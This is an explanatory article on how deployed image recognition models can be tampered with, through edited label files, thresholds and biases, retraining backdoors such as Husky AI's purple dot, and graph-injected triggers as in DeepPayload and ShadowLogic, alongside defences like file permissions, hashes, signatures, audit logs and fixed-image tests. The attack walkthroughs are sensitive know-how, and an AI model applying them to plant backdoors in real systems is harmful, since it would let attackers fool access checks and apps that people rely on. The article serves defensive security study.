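# Tampering with deployed image recognition models on servers and devices, and how signed model files help

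## What a deployed image recognition system stores, and who can change it

Image recognition means getting a computer to name what a picture shows, such as an animal, a road sign or a person at the door. Most current systems use a neural network, a long series of simple calculations whose constants come from training on many example pictures. After training, the developer saves the result as a model file, or a small set of files, and copies it to the machine that will run it, such as a web server, phone or laptop. The deployed system reads the model file from storage when it starts, and what the system can recognise depends on what the file contains.

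An attacker can fool an image recognition system by altering what it sees, with a disguise or a doctored sign, or by changing files other than its program code. If the files are changed, the system still starts normally but gives different answers. How hard it is to change a file depends on which file it is, where it is stored, and what access the attacker already has there.

### From photograph to decision

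Suppose a building site has a camera at its gate, and the gate opens only for people in hard hats. Each frame from the camera goes through the same few stages.

The program first preprocesses the frame by shrinking it to a fixed size and rescaling its colour values to the range used in training. Preprocessing is mostly program code, though the sizes and colour constants are often stored in a small settings file next to the model. An attacker can tamper with preprocessing without changing the network. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI models on phones, describes an attack that inserted code into Android apps to interfere with resizing, rotation and colour normalisation. The apps performed worse although their models were intact.

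The network comes next, and it has two parts. The computation graph lists the operations, such as multiplying, adding and setting negative values to zero, in the order they run. The weights are the numbers those operations use, commonly millions of them. One file often holds both. In Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, where a security researcher built a husky detector and then attacked it, a single file contained all the weights and the whole architecture. Huang and colleagues note that model file formats for phones also package the expected input and output formats and extras such as the labels.

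Out of the network comes a list of raw scores, one per category. Say a worker in a hard hat produces 3.0, 1.0 and 0.0. A standard formula called softmax turns each raw score z into a share p of the total:

p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + e^z₃), and likewise for p₂ and p₃.

Here that gives about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The program holds these scores in memory only briefly and doesn't save them to a file. It matches them to its label list, a short text file whose first three lines read "hard hat", "bare head" and "nobody". The decision threshold is a setting in the code or in a configuration file, and the gate opens if the "hard hat" score reaches 80 percent.

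A bare-headed worker's frame might produce scores of 0.5, 3.0 and 0.0, which give 7 percent for "hard hat" and 88 percent for "bare head". An attacker could swap the first two lines of the label list so that the 88 percent counts as a hard hat, but this would also lock out everyone who wears one, and the site would notice within minutes. Lowering the threshold to 5 percent would let the worker in without locking anyone out. A single change to the weights would have the same effect. The network's last step adds a constant to each score, and raising the constant for "hard hat" by 5 would raise this worker's share from 7 to 92 percent. Changing the computation graph gives an attacker the most freedom, because they can add operations to it, even a second small network that determines the result for certain pictures.

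In a face recognition system, the network turns a face into a row of numbers, and the program compares that row with a face template, which it stored when the person enrolled. An attacker who replaces the template can change whom the system recognizes without modifying the network.

The edits at the gate affect everyone who walks up to it. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes the model err as the attacker chooses when a trigger is present, while the model otherwise behaves normally. For example, the site camera could judge hats correctly except when someone has a green sticker on their jacket. The sticker is the trigger, and the camera would report a hard hat on anyone wearing it. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate and its clean accuracy drop. If 97 of 100 bare-headed people with stickers get through, the attack success rate is 97 percent. If accuracy on ordinary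 frames falls from 95 to 94 percent, the clean accuracy drop is one percentage point. A smaller drop makes the backdoor harder to notice.

### Where the files live

On a company's web server, the model can be an ordinary file in an ordinary directory, and changing that file affects every visitor. The husky detector was stored this way. Anyone who could overwrite its file could control what the site called a husky, but only after a restart, because the server kept using the copy it had already loaded.

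Larger operators often keep models in a cloud storage bucket (a folder that machines reach over the network) or a model registry (a catalogue of versions from which servers fetch the current one). A change to a stored model spreads automatically to the machines that fetch it. *AI Artifacts*, an entry in MITRE D3FEND, a public knowledge base of cyber defences, warns that malicious files in such a store may affect many systems that pull from it. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes records of attacks on AI, describes an attack in which the attacker uploads an altered package under the same name and version tag as the original, and the company's automated deployment fetches it.

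Outsiders can sometimes access these stores. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, includes a record about container registries, which hold packaged server software. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private registries exposed on the internet through misconfiguration. About 70 percent also allowed strangers to write to them, and the exposed registries contained over 1,000 different AI models.

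A phone app carries its model in the package that users download, so any user can take their copy apart. Researchers at the security company Skyld did this with Google Photos, according to MITRE ATLAS. Some models were stored unencrypted among the app's assets, and some were part of its compiled code. Others were encrypted on disk, so the researchers captured them in memory after the app had decrypted them. Editing the model in one user's copy does not affect anyone else's. To reach other people, an attacker has to get the altered app onto their phones, which would require a supply chain compromise, according to the ATLAS entry on backdoored Android apps.

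The fourth place is the operating system's volume, where Apple, for example, keeps the models that come with its computers. Apple seals that volume cryptographically, and even an administrator cannot write to it in normal use.

### What different attackers can do

The same file can be out of reach for one attacker and trivial for another. It helps to rank them by access.

| Access | What it allows | What it normally leaves out of reach |
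|---|---|---|
| Supplies images only | Disguises, printed patterns, faked video | Every stored file |
| Reads files | Copying the model and testing in private which pictures fool it | Any change to the model |
| Writes files as an ordinary user | Replacing models that this account may write to | Files that belong to the administrator or the system |
| Acts as administrator | Replacing nearly any file, including the programs that check files | A sealed system volume, isolated hardware, other machines |
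| Controls the boot process | Choosing which operating system starts, and so which checks run | Keys inside separate hardware, other machines |

Read access to a model matters because it helps an attacker work out what to change. A white-box attacker knows both the architecture and the weights, while a gray-box attacker knows only the architecture. Much defence research only tries to keep models secret, which does not by itself stop anyone from replacing them. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the proposed defences deal with theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

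Whether an attacker who can read the model files can also change them depends on file permissions. If the account that runs a web server also owns the model directory, perhaps so that it can download updates, an attacker can use a flaw in the web application to change the model without administrator access.

An attacker's starting access also matters. A local attacker already has an account or a running program on the target machine, or physical control of it. A remote attacker must first break in over a network, or alter the model before the machine downloads it. MITRE ATLAS records a campaign against Ray, a framework for running AI workloads on clusters of computers. Ray's job interface runs any code it receives without requiring a login, and default settings may expose it to the internet. A remote attacker who runs a job this way becomes a local attacker on the cluster. Intruders had used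 such clusters for at least seven months when researchers at Oligo, a security company, reported the campaign.

An attacker can use the model file itself to break into a system. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can contain instructions that the computer executes when it loads the file. ReversingLabs, another security company, found models on the public repository Hugging Face that opened a remote-control connection to the attacker as soon as someone loaded them.

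The owner of a device can also change what is stored on it, because owners have physical control and often administrator rights. They have a motive whenever somebody else relies on what the device reports, as a bank does when it checks a customer's face through the customer's phone. Two people passed the face check of a Shanghai government tax office using customised phones they had bought for the purpose. According to PromptRiskDB, a virtual camera app fed the check a generated video in place of the live picture. The pair used that access to invoice supposed clients of a shell company and collected $77 million.

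Huang and colleagues classify attackers of on-device models by where they interfere. An input-level adversary controls only the data that reaches the model. A model-level adversary accesses the stored model to copy it or alter its weights or computation graph. An execution-level adversary observes or disturbs the running process, for example by reading a decrypted model from memory. They consider the model-level adversary often the most realistic, because developers ship the model to every device and attackers can work on their own installation. Execution-level attacks are practical on the attacker's own phone but much harder on a phone someone else is using.

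Input-level attacks rank low in their survey, since users normally decide what their own cameras see. This also limits backdoors, which do nothing until the trigger appears in a picture, because access to the model gives no control over the camera. Somebody who planted the green-sticker backdoor in a thousand strangers' phones would still have to get green stickers in front of those phones' cameras. At the site gate this is easy, because the attacker can walk up wearing a sticker. An edit that needs no trigger, like the raised constant for "hard hat", works on whatever the camera sees but is easier to spot.

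### Has the administrator already won?

A serious objection to worrying about tampered weights is that an administrator has little reason to change them. The same person can replace the recognition program, rewrite its output, switch off the logs or open the gate from the control panel. They can also edit any check that runs on the machine, because the check is itself a program. On this view, the only defence worth paying for is keeping intruders from becoming administrators.

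Software companies do reason this way. MITRE ATLAS describes how researchers at the security company Lumia extracted login tokens from the memory of desktop chat applications and reported the problem to three vendors. Anthropic closed the report as informational because the attack was local. OpenAI did the same and said that a fix was up to Microsoft. Microsoft replied that the attack did not bypass a security boundary. The case did not involve a vision model, but vendors could easily respond the same way to a report about an edited model file on a user's own PC.

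The objection is correct for the one machine, and hashes and signatures that the administrator can switch off do not change that. But intruders usually want something beyond the machine, and an altered model can be more useful for getting it than an open control panel.

One reason is that tampering with a model is hard to notice. Opening a gate by remote command leaves a log entry and puzzles the guard, whereas a backdoored camera leaves a record that a person in a hard hat came through. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a running model that makes only a few small changes to its weights, to minimise the risk of malfunctions or other detectable side effects. A reviewer can also spot a suspicious line of code by reading it, but can't spot a suspicious weight among millions that way. Comparing fingerprints, however, exposes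 an edited model as surely as an edited program, so the tampering stays hidden only where nobody compares model files.

Altering the model also gives intruders persistence. MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model* defines the technique partly by the lasting change it gives the adversary. Intruders lose their access when the staff fix the vulnerability and change the passwords, but the altered model stays. If the staff reinstall the program and then restore the same model from storage, any backdoor in it returns too.

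The objection is weakest where other people trust the output. The administrator of one build server may decide what a hundred other machines load without having any rights on those machines. A phone's owner controls the phone, but that control alone doesn't get them anything from the bank. Many attackers in the table above are not administrators and need only an account that can upload to a registry. The objection therefore holds for a home PC whose results concern only its owner, but it has little force for a shared registry. It does show that a check has to be somewhere the attacker cannot write: on another machine, on a sealed volume, or in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the main operating system can neither read nor change.

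### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into 64 characters, which begin with 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Changing a single byte changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer records the model's hash at release. Before loading the model, a program on the machine called the verifier computes the hash again and rejects the file if the two hashes differ.

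An attacker can also compute a hash, however, so if the expected value is in a text file next to the model, the attacker can replace both. The Embrace The Red researcher added a SHA-256 check to the husky detector and described the gain as modest, since an intruder now has to tamper with two things instead of one and has more chances of setting off an alert.

A digital signature closes that gap because producing one requires a private key that the developer never puts on the machine. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the model file is 4. The developer raises 4 to the seventh power to get 16,384, divides by 33, and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The verifier cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If an attacker edits the model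 so that its hash becomes 5, the old signature still yields 4 and the verifier rejects the file. The attacker would need the signature 14 instead, and could find it by trial and error with numbers this small. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes trial and error impractical.

Signing still leaves two weaknesses. The verifier and its copy of the public key are also stored on a machine, and anyone who can replace them can get any model accepted. Signing also doesn't protect against earlier tampering. According to PromptRiskDB's entry *Poison AI Model*, it guarantees that nobody has manipulated the model after it was signed. If a developer unknowingly signs a model that contains a backdoor, the signature is still valid, even under an open standard such as OpenSSF Model Signing.

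### What has happened outside the laboratory

The July 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS classes 18 of its 68 case studies as incidents and the other 50 as exercises, which are demonstrations by researchers and security testers. No one altered a deployed vision model in any of the 18 incidents.

Attackers have targeted vision systems through the images they process rather than by changing the models. In another case besides the Shanghai tax fraud, a man got past ID.me's identity checks with forged driving licences, wearing the same wig in the licence photograph and the selfie. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and received at least $3.4 million before the authorities caught him. Makers of phishing sites altered brand logos and evaded the image classifier that looked for them, although other parts of the same detection system still flagged the sites. A criminal group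 sold a deepfake tool, ProKYC, for opening accounts at financial services such as cryptocurrency exchanges.

Huang and colleagues rank input-level attacks low, which seems to contradict this, but they consider an attacker who targets somebody else's phone. In the identity frauds, the attacker was the user and could show the camera anything.

Clearview AI, which sells face search to police forces, misconfigured its code repository so that anyone could register an account. An outside researcher found production credentials there, along with copies of the company's applications and keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE ATLAS notes that an attacker with the same access could have made the system misclassify images in ways they chose, but it records no case of anyone doing so.

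The catalogue also grades each technique by the evidence behind it. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The catalogue grades hiding malware in a model file as Realized, and changing a model's weights or architecture as Demonstrated. The three cases that PromptRiskDB lists under weight poisoning are all exercises. The grades may change quickly, since MITRE (2026) now publishes a release every month.

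The gap could mean that criminals don't bother tampering with weights because a wig or a rented deepfake tool already pays, which the sums above make plausible. It could also mean that some tampering has gone unseen. A catalogue like this includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported, and a good backdoor barely changes the system's everyday behaviour. An operator who never compares the model on the server with the developer's release would have nothing to report.

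## Husky AI: overwriting the model file of a web server

The husky detector mentioned above is Husky AI, a website that tells visitors whether a picture they upload contains a husky. A researcher who signs his posts as Johann built it in 2020 as a practice target and introduced it in Embrace The Red's *The machine learning pipeline and attacks*. He both attacked and defended the site. Nobody was trying to catch him, so the exercise is better evidence of how tampering works than of how often an intruder would go undetected.

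Johann collected about 1,300 pictures of huskies and 3,000 of other things through Bing, and trained a network with 3,304,769 weights on them. According to Embrace The Red's *Husky AI*, the network got about 84 percent of the validation pictures right, which he had kept out of training to measure accuracy. The web server is a small Python program that shrinks each upload to 128 by 128 pixels, runs it through the network and sends back a score between 0 and 100 percent. Johann pointed out in Embrace The Red's *MLOps* that nothing checked that the model file was the one he had trained.

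Before attacking, he made a threat model, a systematic list of what could go wrong. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes how he drew the site in a Microsoft tool, which generated a list of 96 possible threats. He rated the protection against a changed model file as weak, and found no protection against an intruder who changes the file and then denies it. He didn't mind people reading the model, and would have published the weights if GitHub had accepted a file that large.

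The attacks require an intruder who can already write to the model file. In a separate post on Embrace The Red, Johann describes how a remote attacker could gain that access. The attacker first takes over an engineer's laptop, for example by phishing. Engineers often run a helper program that keeps their login keys unlocked so they don't have to retype a passphrase for every server. An intruder on the laptop can use the same helper to log in to the production server, however strong the passphrase is.

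### Changing one number

By the last step of the network, the picture has become 128 numbers, h₁ to h₁₂₈. The network multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and adds one more constant, the bias b:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₁₂₈h₁₂₈ + b

The sigmoid function then turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z (the log-odds) of 0 gives a score of 50 percent, 2 gives 88 percent, and −7 gives 0.09 percent. In the original model the bias was −0.043, too small to matter much. Johann changed the bias and scored a picture of a plush rabbit. Embrace The Red reports a score of 0.08 percent with a bias of 1 and 86 percent with a bias of 100.

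Those two scores don't fit the two biases. A score of 0.08 percent means that z was between −7.2 and −7.1, allowing for rounding. Raising the bias from 1 to 100 adds 99 to z, giving about 92 and a score that rounds to 100 percent even with many decimal places. Raising it from 1 to 10 adds 9, giving a z of about 1.8 or 1.9 and a score of 86 or 87 percent. In an earlier post on Embrace The Red, Johann scored the rabbit on the untouched model and got 0.038 percent. Starting from that score, a bias of 10 should give about 90 percent, which is close to the reported score but not equal to it. Very probably, the bias was 10 and the printed 100 is a mistake.

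The slip somewhat changes the attack's effect. A bias of 100 would make practically any picture pass as a husky, but with a bias of 10, a picture that the original model scored below about 0.004 percent would still score under 50 percent.

Either way, the score of every picture rises, because the bias doesn't depend on the picture. Adding 9 to z multiplies the odds of "husky" by about 8,100, so a cat picture that scored 1 percent before would now score almost 99 percent. In *Fault Sneaking Attack*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) call this the global effect of changing a network's parameters, and give it as one reason a subtle attack on the weights is harder than a subtle attack on a single picture.

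Johann took the idea from *Hacking Neural Networks* (Kissner, 2019), which uses the example of an iris scanner with "Access Granted" as one of its possible answers. Kissner chose the last layer because each bias there belongs to one answer, whereas it is hard to tell what a single number deeper in the network does. The attack needs no training and no pictures, but it is easy to notice, because a model that always answers "husky" would be right only about 30 percent of the time on a mix of pictures like the one Johann collected.

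### Teaching the network a purple dot

For his second attack, Johann planted a backdoor. Any picture with a big purple dot in the lower right corner was supposed to score as a husky.

Johann couldn't work out by hand which of the 3.3 million weights to change, so he used training to find them. A training program runs a picture through the network, measures how far the score is from the assigned label, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Johann loaded the finished model and trained it 14 more times on a single dotted picture labelled "husky". The result was promising, but the network had also learned to associate white backgrounds with huskies, and a completely white image scored over 70 percent. He added a plain white image labelled "not husky" and trained on the pair 25 times. After that, the dot triggered the husky label, but a white background alone mostly didn't. He judged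 this from the scores of the dotted pictures he had made, and gave no attack success rate for a larger set.

The retraining also made the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. The training set had only two images, so nothing in it kept the network's other answers from changing, and Kissner had warned that this kind of retraining can make a network forget what it knew. When Johann ran the altered model on 1,316 validation images, it got 71 percent right, down from the mid-80s. Clean accuracy therefore fell by about 13 percentage points, which means some 170 extra mistakes. Most of the ordinary test pictures he looked at scored higher than before, so the altered model was more likely to call a picture a husky.

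Johann could measure this because he had the validation images. The attacker in his scenario has only the model file, which contains the weights but not the images or their labels. Trying a few pictures wouldn't help much, because out of ten, the original model would get one or two wrong and the altered one about three, a difference that could be due to chance. A patient attacker could download a few hundred labelled dog pictures, as Johann did for training, and use them to measure the drop in accuracy. Suitable pictures would be much harder to find for an iris scanner or a factory camera.

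The drop is this large because the method is crude. Johann thought it would be better to mix dotted pictures into the original training data. Other researchers have changed a model's answers for chosen pictures while lowering its accuracy by about one point.

### Waiting for the restart

Like any change to this file, the altered model took effect only after the web server restarted. An attacker could restart the server, wait for someone else to do it, or try to crash it so that it had to be restarted. This can be an obstacle, because an attacker who can write to the file may not have permission to restart the server.

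The delay also gives the defender some time, but it complicates the repair. If the staff find the altered file after a restart and restore the original, the server keeps using the altered model until they restart it again.

### File permissions

Johann's first defence was to restrict who has permission to write to the model file. This stops an intruder whose account lacks that permission, such as one who exploits a flaw in a web program that is only allowed to read the model.

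A log entry that Johann printed in a later post on Embrace The Red shows that the model file belonged to the "ubuntu" account and had permission code 664, which lets the owner and the owner's group read and change the file and everyone else only read it. Anyone logged in as "ubuntu" could therefore overwrite the model without administrator rights. A stricter setup would give the file to an account used only for installing new models.

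Some account must still be able to install model files, and an attacker who steals its login gets past the restriction, as happened with the hijacked laptop. Johann's answer was to give engineers temporary access for each task, so that their laptops don't have permanent access to production.

### A hash check at start-up

The second defence was the SHA-256 check, which stopped the server from starting if the model's hash had changed. This catches both of his attacks, as well as accidents such as a partly copied file. An attacker can still cause an outage by damaging the file, but the outage would be noticed.

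An attacker who can edit the expected hash or the checking code can bypass this defence. Johann wrote that the server reads the hash from a separate metadata file, but the code he printed has it inside the program. If the login that owns the model also owns the program and the metadata file, an intruder using that login can bypass the check with about a minute of extra work. The check is effective when the program and the hash belong to an account that the login for installing models can't access. A digital signature would also stop an intruder who can edit the stored hash, but not one who can delete the check.

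If a program reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, an attacker could swap the file in between, so it is safer to hash and load the same copy in memory. The program also has to check the hash before loading the model, because loading can run code hidden in the file. In a later post on Embrace The Red, Johann added a layer containing Python code to the same husky model, and the code ran as soon as he loaded the file.

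Asking the server for the model file's hash doesn't help if an intruder controls the server, because the intruder can report the hash of the original model while running a different one. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) makes the same point about dishonest cloud providers.

### Audit logs

A second problem in Johann's threat model was that he couldn't prove who had changed the file. In November 2020 he set up the Linux audit daemon, a system program that records access to chosen files, to watch the model file. He then copied the file to a temporary folder. The log entry gave the time to a fraction of a second, the account ("ubuntu") and the program that did the copying. The test only involved reading the model, as a thief would, but the rule also covered writing, so overwriting the file should leave a similar entry.

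A log doesn't prevent tampering, but it can trigger an alarm before the next restart and help staff trace the break-in afterwards. It identifies only the account used, so if several engineers share the "ubuntu" login, or an intruder uses an engineer's key, the entry looks the same as one for a legitimate update. Johann suggests comparing the entry with login times. Comparing it with the list of planned deployments also helps, since a model change outside those deployments is worth investigating.

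An intruder with administrator rights can delete the log entries or turn off logging, so Johann recommends sending the entries quickly to another machine. The intruder can still stop later entries from being sent, but can't delete those already sent without compromising the other machine too.

### Regular tests on fixed images

Johann also proposed regularly sending the same pictures to the live site and checking that the scores don't change. This tests the model the server is using, whereas the other three defences concern the file. It can therefore detect an altered model even if the attacker has removed the hash check, and it would also detect tampering with the program that resizes the pictures.

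A test that includes pictures the system should reject would catch the raised bias, because a picture of a rabbit would now score 86 percent. A test that used only clear pictures of huskies would miss it, since their scores were already high. Kissner gives another reason to test with pictures that should be rejected, which is that a stored picture that opens the door is worth stealing.

The purple-dot model would probably fail too. Its accuracy fell by 13 points, so at least 13 percent of its answers on the validation images changed. With ten randomly chosen test pictures, the chance of seeing a changed answer is about 75 percent, and with twenty it is about 94 percent. Comparing exact scores would detect more changes, because many scores shift without crossing the 50 percent line. Legitimate updates also change the scores, so the staff have to record new expected scores with each release.

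A more careful backdoor could pass this kind of test, because the defender doesn't know the trigger and has no reason to put a purple dot on a test picture. He and colleagues tried such a test on a traffic sign model they had altered to misread stop signs but still recognise the others. Two ordinary pictures exposed the change only 10.6 percent of the time. Two pictures specially adjusted so that small changes to the weights would alter the model's answer exposed it every time. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) tested 270 altered models and similarly found that ordinary pictures got a different label in only 7.1 percent of cases. They also showed that whoever runs the server can learn to recognise the specially adjusted pictures and answer them from a saved copy of the original model.

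## DeepPayload: adding a hidden branch to the models inside Android apps

The purple-dot backdoor lowered Husky AI's accuracy by about 13 points because retraining changed weights that ordinary pictures also depend on. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) avoided that loss by leaving the weights alone and adding new operations to the computation graph. They also chose this method because models inside phone apps usually come in formats made for running a network, not for training it, so an attacker can't simply load one and retrain it as Johann did.

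DeepPayload describes an attacker who has the model file from an app but none of the training pictures. One example is a security camera that looks for trespassers. After the attacker changes the model, the camera still reports anyone who enters the prohibited area, unless that person is holding the trigger object.

### A switch made of arithmetic

An ordinary program can hide a backdoor in an "if" statement: if the trigger is there, give the attacker's answer, otherwise give the normal one. The usual operations of an image network run on every picture, with no "if" among them, so Li and colleagues built the choice out of multiplication and addition:

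output = a × mask + b × (1 − mask)

Here a is the answer the attacker wants and b is the original model's answer. The mask is 1 if the trigger is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. A second, much smaller network, the trigger detector, looks at the same picture and estimates the probability that it contains the trigger. A few simple operations then turn a probability above 0.5 into a mask of 1 and anything lower into a mask of 0. (The paper also gives the condition as "above 0", but that would leave the backdoor on nearly all the time, since a detector rarely reports a probability of exactly zero.)

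Li and colleagues use the example of a model that tells cats from dogs. The attacker wants it to answer "dog" with a probability of 0.99 whenever a red alert icon is in view, so a is 0.01 for "cat" and 0.99 for "dog". Suppose the original model gives a photograph of a cat 0.92 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog". Without the icon, the detector might report 0.03, which makes the mask 0:

cat = 0.01 × 0 + 0.92 × 1 = 0.92

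dog = 0.99 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.08

If somebody holds up a phone showing the icon next to the cat, the detector might report 0.97, which makes the mask 1:

cat = 0.01 × 1 + 0.92 × 0 = 0.01

dog = 0.99 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.99

The original network still computes the right answer in the second case, but multiplying by zero discards it. When the mask is 0, the altered model's output is identical to the original's. The backdoor can therefore harm ordinary use only when the detector falsely detects a trigger.

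To insert the backdoor, a program decodes the model file into its graph, finds the graph's input and output, and connects the detector and the switch between them. It then writes a new model file that accepts the same pictures and returns its answer under the same name, so the app loads it without any change to its code.

### Training the detector

Johann's dot was always in the same corner, but a real object can be anywhere in the frame, near or far, tilted or badly lit, and an attacker is unlikely to have thousands of photographs of it. Li and colleagues started with five photographs of each trigger. Their software pasted the trigger into 13,394 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, varying the trigger's size, angle and brightness. It also pasted in unrelated images labelled "no trigger", so that the detector wouldn't learn to react to anything that looked pasted. Training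 took about an hour. An attacker can do all this before seeing the victim's model, and can use the same detector against many apps.

The detector scans the picture in patches and passes on only the strongest response from anywhere in it, so an icon in a corner counts as much as one in the centre. The patches range from 7 to 91 pixels wide, in a picture 160 pixels wide, which lets the detector pick up both distant and close triggers. The detector has only 30,625 weights. MobileNetV2, a standard network for phones, had 74 times as many and was less accurate on real photographs when the researchers retrained it to do the same job.

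### How well the backdoor worked

Thirty volunteers each took 12 photographs, a mix of indoor shots, outdoor shots and portraits. Some showed no trigger, and in the rest the trigger was an alert icon on a phone screen, a handwritten letter T or a face mask.

When the trigger was the alert icon, the detector classified 93.5 percent of the photographs correctly. Li and colleagues call this the backdoor's success rate, but it also counts ordinary photographs that the detector correctly ignored. The attack success rate in the strict sense, the share of photographs with the icon that set off the backdoor, was 89.3 percent. Of all the photographs that set off the backdoor, 97.4 percent contained the icon. These percentages are consistent with 84 photographs with the icon, of which the detector caught 75, and 86 without it, of which it wrongly flagged two.

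The detector did worse on the less conspicuous triggers. It detected 73.2 percent of the face masks and 58.1 percent of the hand-written Ts, which vary more from person to person. An attacker who is present can often make up for a weak detector by holding the trigger closer or trying again.

The researchers added the alert-icon backdoor to five well-known image classifiers and tested each on 2,000 ordinary pictures. Accuracy fell by between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points. Only false alarms can lower accuracy, so the detector must have fired on between one and two percent of the pictures that the models had previously classified correctly. Users of a photo filter would hardly notice, but in an app that checks faces, a similar false-alarm rate would let in one or two of every hundred strangers who weren't carrying a trigger. The backdoor added between 0.2 and 1.3 milliseconds of computing time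 per picture on a server, and a phone would probably need longer.

DeepPayload reduced accuracy much more in a later test. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it with the hand-written T and added it to four of the same classifiers. The two designed for phones lost 6 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, while the larger ResNet50 and VGG16 lost 37 and 35. Wei and colleagues suggest that the addition may disrupt how these deeper networks extract features. That explanation seems inconsistent with the design, because the detector runs beside the original network and never feeds into it. For ResNet50's accuracy to fall by 37 points from 68%, the detector must have fired on more than half of the ordinary pictures.

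The colour scale is a likelier cause. The standard versions of ResNet50 and VGG16 in Keras, a popular programming library, take colour values in a different range from the two phone models, and a detector trained on one range could easily misfire on the other. If this mismatch caused the huge losses, a careful attacker would fix it. The attack would also not be quite as independent of the victim's model as Li and colleagues claim, since the attacker would have to know how the app prepares its pictures.

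### Fifty-four apps from Google Play

To see how many real apps were open to the attack, Li and colleagues downloaded 43,507 apps from Google Play. Of these, 116 contained a model for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, or for its phone version, TensorFlow Lite. A program unpacked each of the 116 apps, added the backdoor to its model and put the app back together. Afterwards, 54 of them still ran normally.

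For most of the apps, the only test of a successful attack was whether people could use the app without a crash. The 54 included a payment app with more than 100 million downloads, a bank's app and a screening app for diabetic eye disease. Many of the others were demonstrations or toys, and only 21 had more than 100,000 downloads.

The researchers demonstrated the trigger in three apps. One warned drivers about traffic signs, and the modified version announced "no stopping" for a stop sign with a trigger sticker on it. Another read out banknotes for blind users, and it identified a 20-euro note with a hand-written sign on it as 500 Hungarian forints, which is worth far less.

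The third app checked faces, so its model output a row of numbers instead of a category. Li and colleagues ran a photograph of the owner through the extracted model and used the resulting numbers as the answer a. Anyone who held up the trigger then matched the owner. The attack didn't change the stored template, so checking only the template would not have revealed it.

Of the 62 apps that resisted, 28 did so only because the researchers' program couldn't handle their file formats, data types or kinds of input. Li and colleagues expected a better program to handle most of these. The other 34 had protection against repackaging. Such an app might check its signature when it starts, and quit if someone other than its developer signed it.

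The researchers uploaded the altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and none of the programs flagged them. Most of these programs look for suspicious code, and the attack hadn't changed any code.

### What Android's signature covers

Every Android app comes as a package that its developer has signed, and a phone won't install a package whose contents don't match the signature. The signature covers the program code and the other files in the package, including any models, and in current versions of the signing scheme it covers practically every byte. Changing a single weight in a packaged model therefore invalidates the developer's signature.

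But anyone can create a signing key, so a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer is the bank whose logo is on the app. Someone who repackages an app can sign the result with a new key, and a phone that allows apps from outside the official store may well install it.

Android accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed version, or with a new key that the original signer has approved. The attacker's key is neither, so the altered app can't replace the genuine one on a victim's phone. The victim would have to delete the genuine app first, or never have had it. Google Play won't accept the altered package as a new version of the original either. The attacker has to distribute it another way, such as sending a link in a message, using an unofficial app store, publishing a lookalike under a different name, or installing it on an unlocked phone left unattended.

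None of the 54 altered apps was distributed to users. The study shows that the models were easy to replace once an attacker had the package, but it gives little evidence of how many users an attacker could have reached. Someone who has persuaded a victim to install a fake banking app can simply record the password. The backdoored model is more useful to an attacker who wants an app, such as the traffic sign app, to work properly for months and fail on one occasion.

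Android's package signature doesn't cover files that an app downloads after installation, a gap that matters more for genuine apps. Many apps download their models this way so that developers can update them without releasing a new version of the app. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could intercept such a download and substitute another model. If the app keeps its models in storage that other apps can write to, a malicious app on the same phone could search for them and replace them. In both cases, the victim has the genuine app from the official store, with a valid signature.

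These apps need their own check. The developer can sign every model and put the public key inside the app, so that the app can verify each model it downloads. The package signature protects the public key, so an attacker who only controls the download can't replace the key. An encrypted connection protects the model on its way to the phone, but doesn't help if someone has already replaced the file on the download server. A hash built into the app would catch a replacement in transit or on the server, but it would also reject the developer's next model update until users had updated the app.

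### The same idea in other formats

DeepPayload worked on TensorFlow models. Three years later, *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024) applied the same idea to ONNX, a format that many machine learning programs can read. Wickens, Schulz and Bonner work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems. They present the technique as new, although for images it closely resembles DeepPayload.

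Their first version was simpler than DeepPayload because it needed no trained detector. A few added operations checked whether any part of the picture was pure red, and if so, the model output "tench", a kind of fish. The researchers printed results for 11 pictures, including a hammer, a geyser and several dogs. The altered model labelled all 11 correctly, but labelled them all "tench" when a red square was added in the corner. Eleven pictures are enough to show that the mechanism works, but too few to measure any drop in accuracy on unaltered pictures. An ordinary photograph containing a patch of pure red would also set off this backdoor.

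Other versions used the model's own output as the trigger. One changed every "German shepherd" to "Pomeranian", so the picture needed no mark. Another altered YOLO, a network that finds several objects in a video frame and draws a box around each. When it detected a person and a cup in the same scene, it left the person out of its results. This is a more realistic threat than a square added to a digital photograph, because anybody can carry a cup past a camera. But the backdoor will also activate by accident sooner or later, when someone who doesn't know about it appears with a cup.

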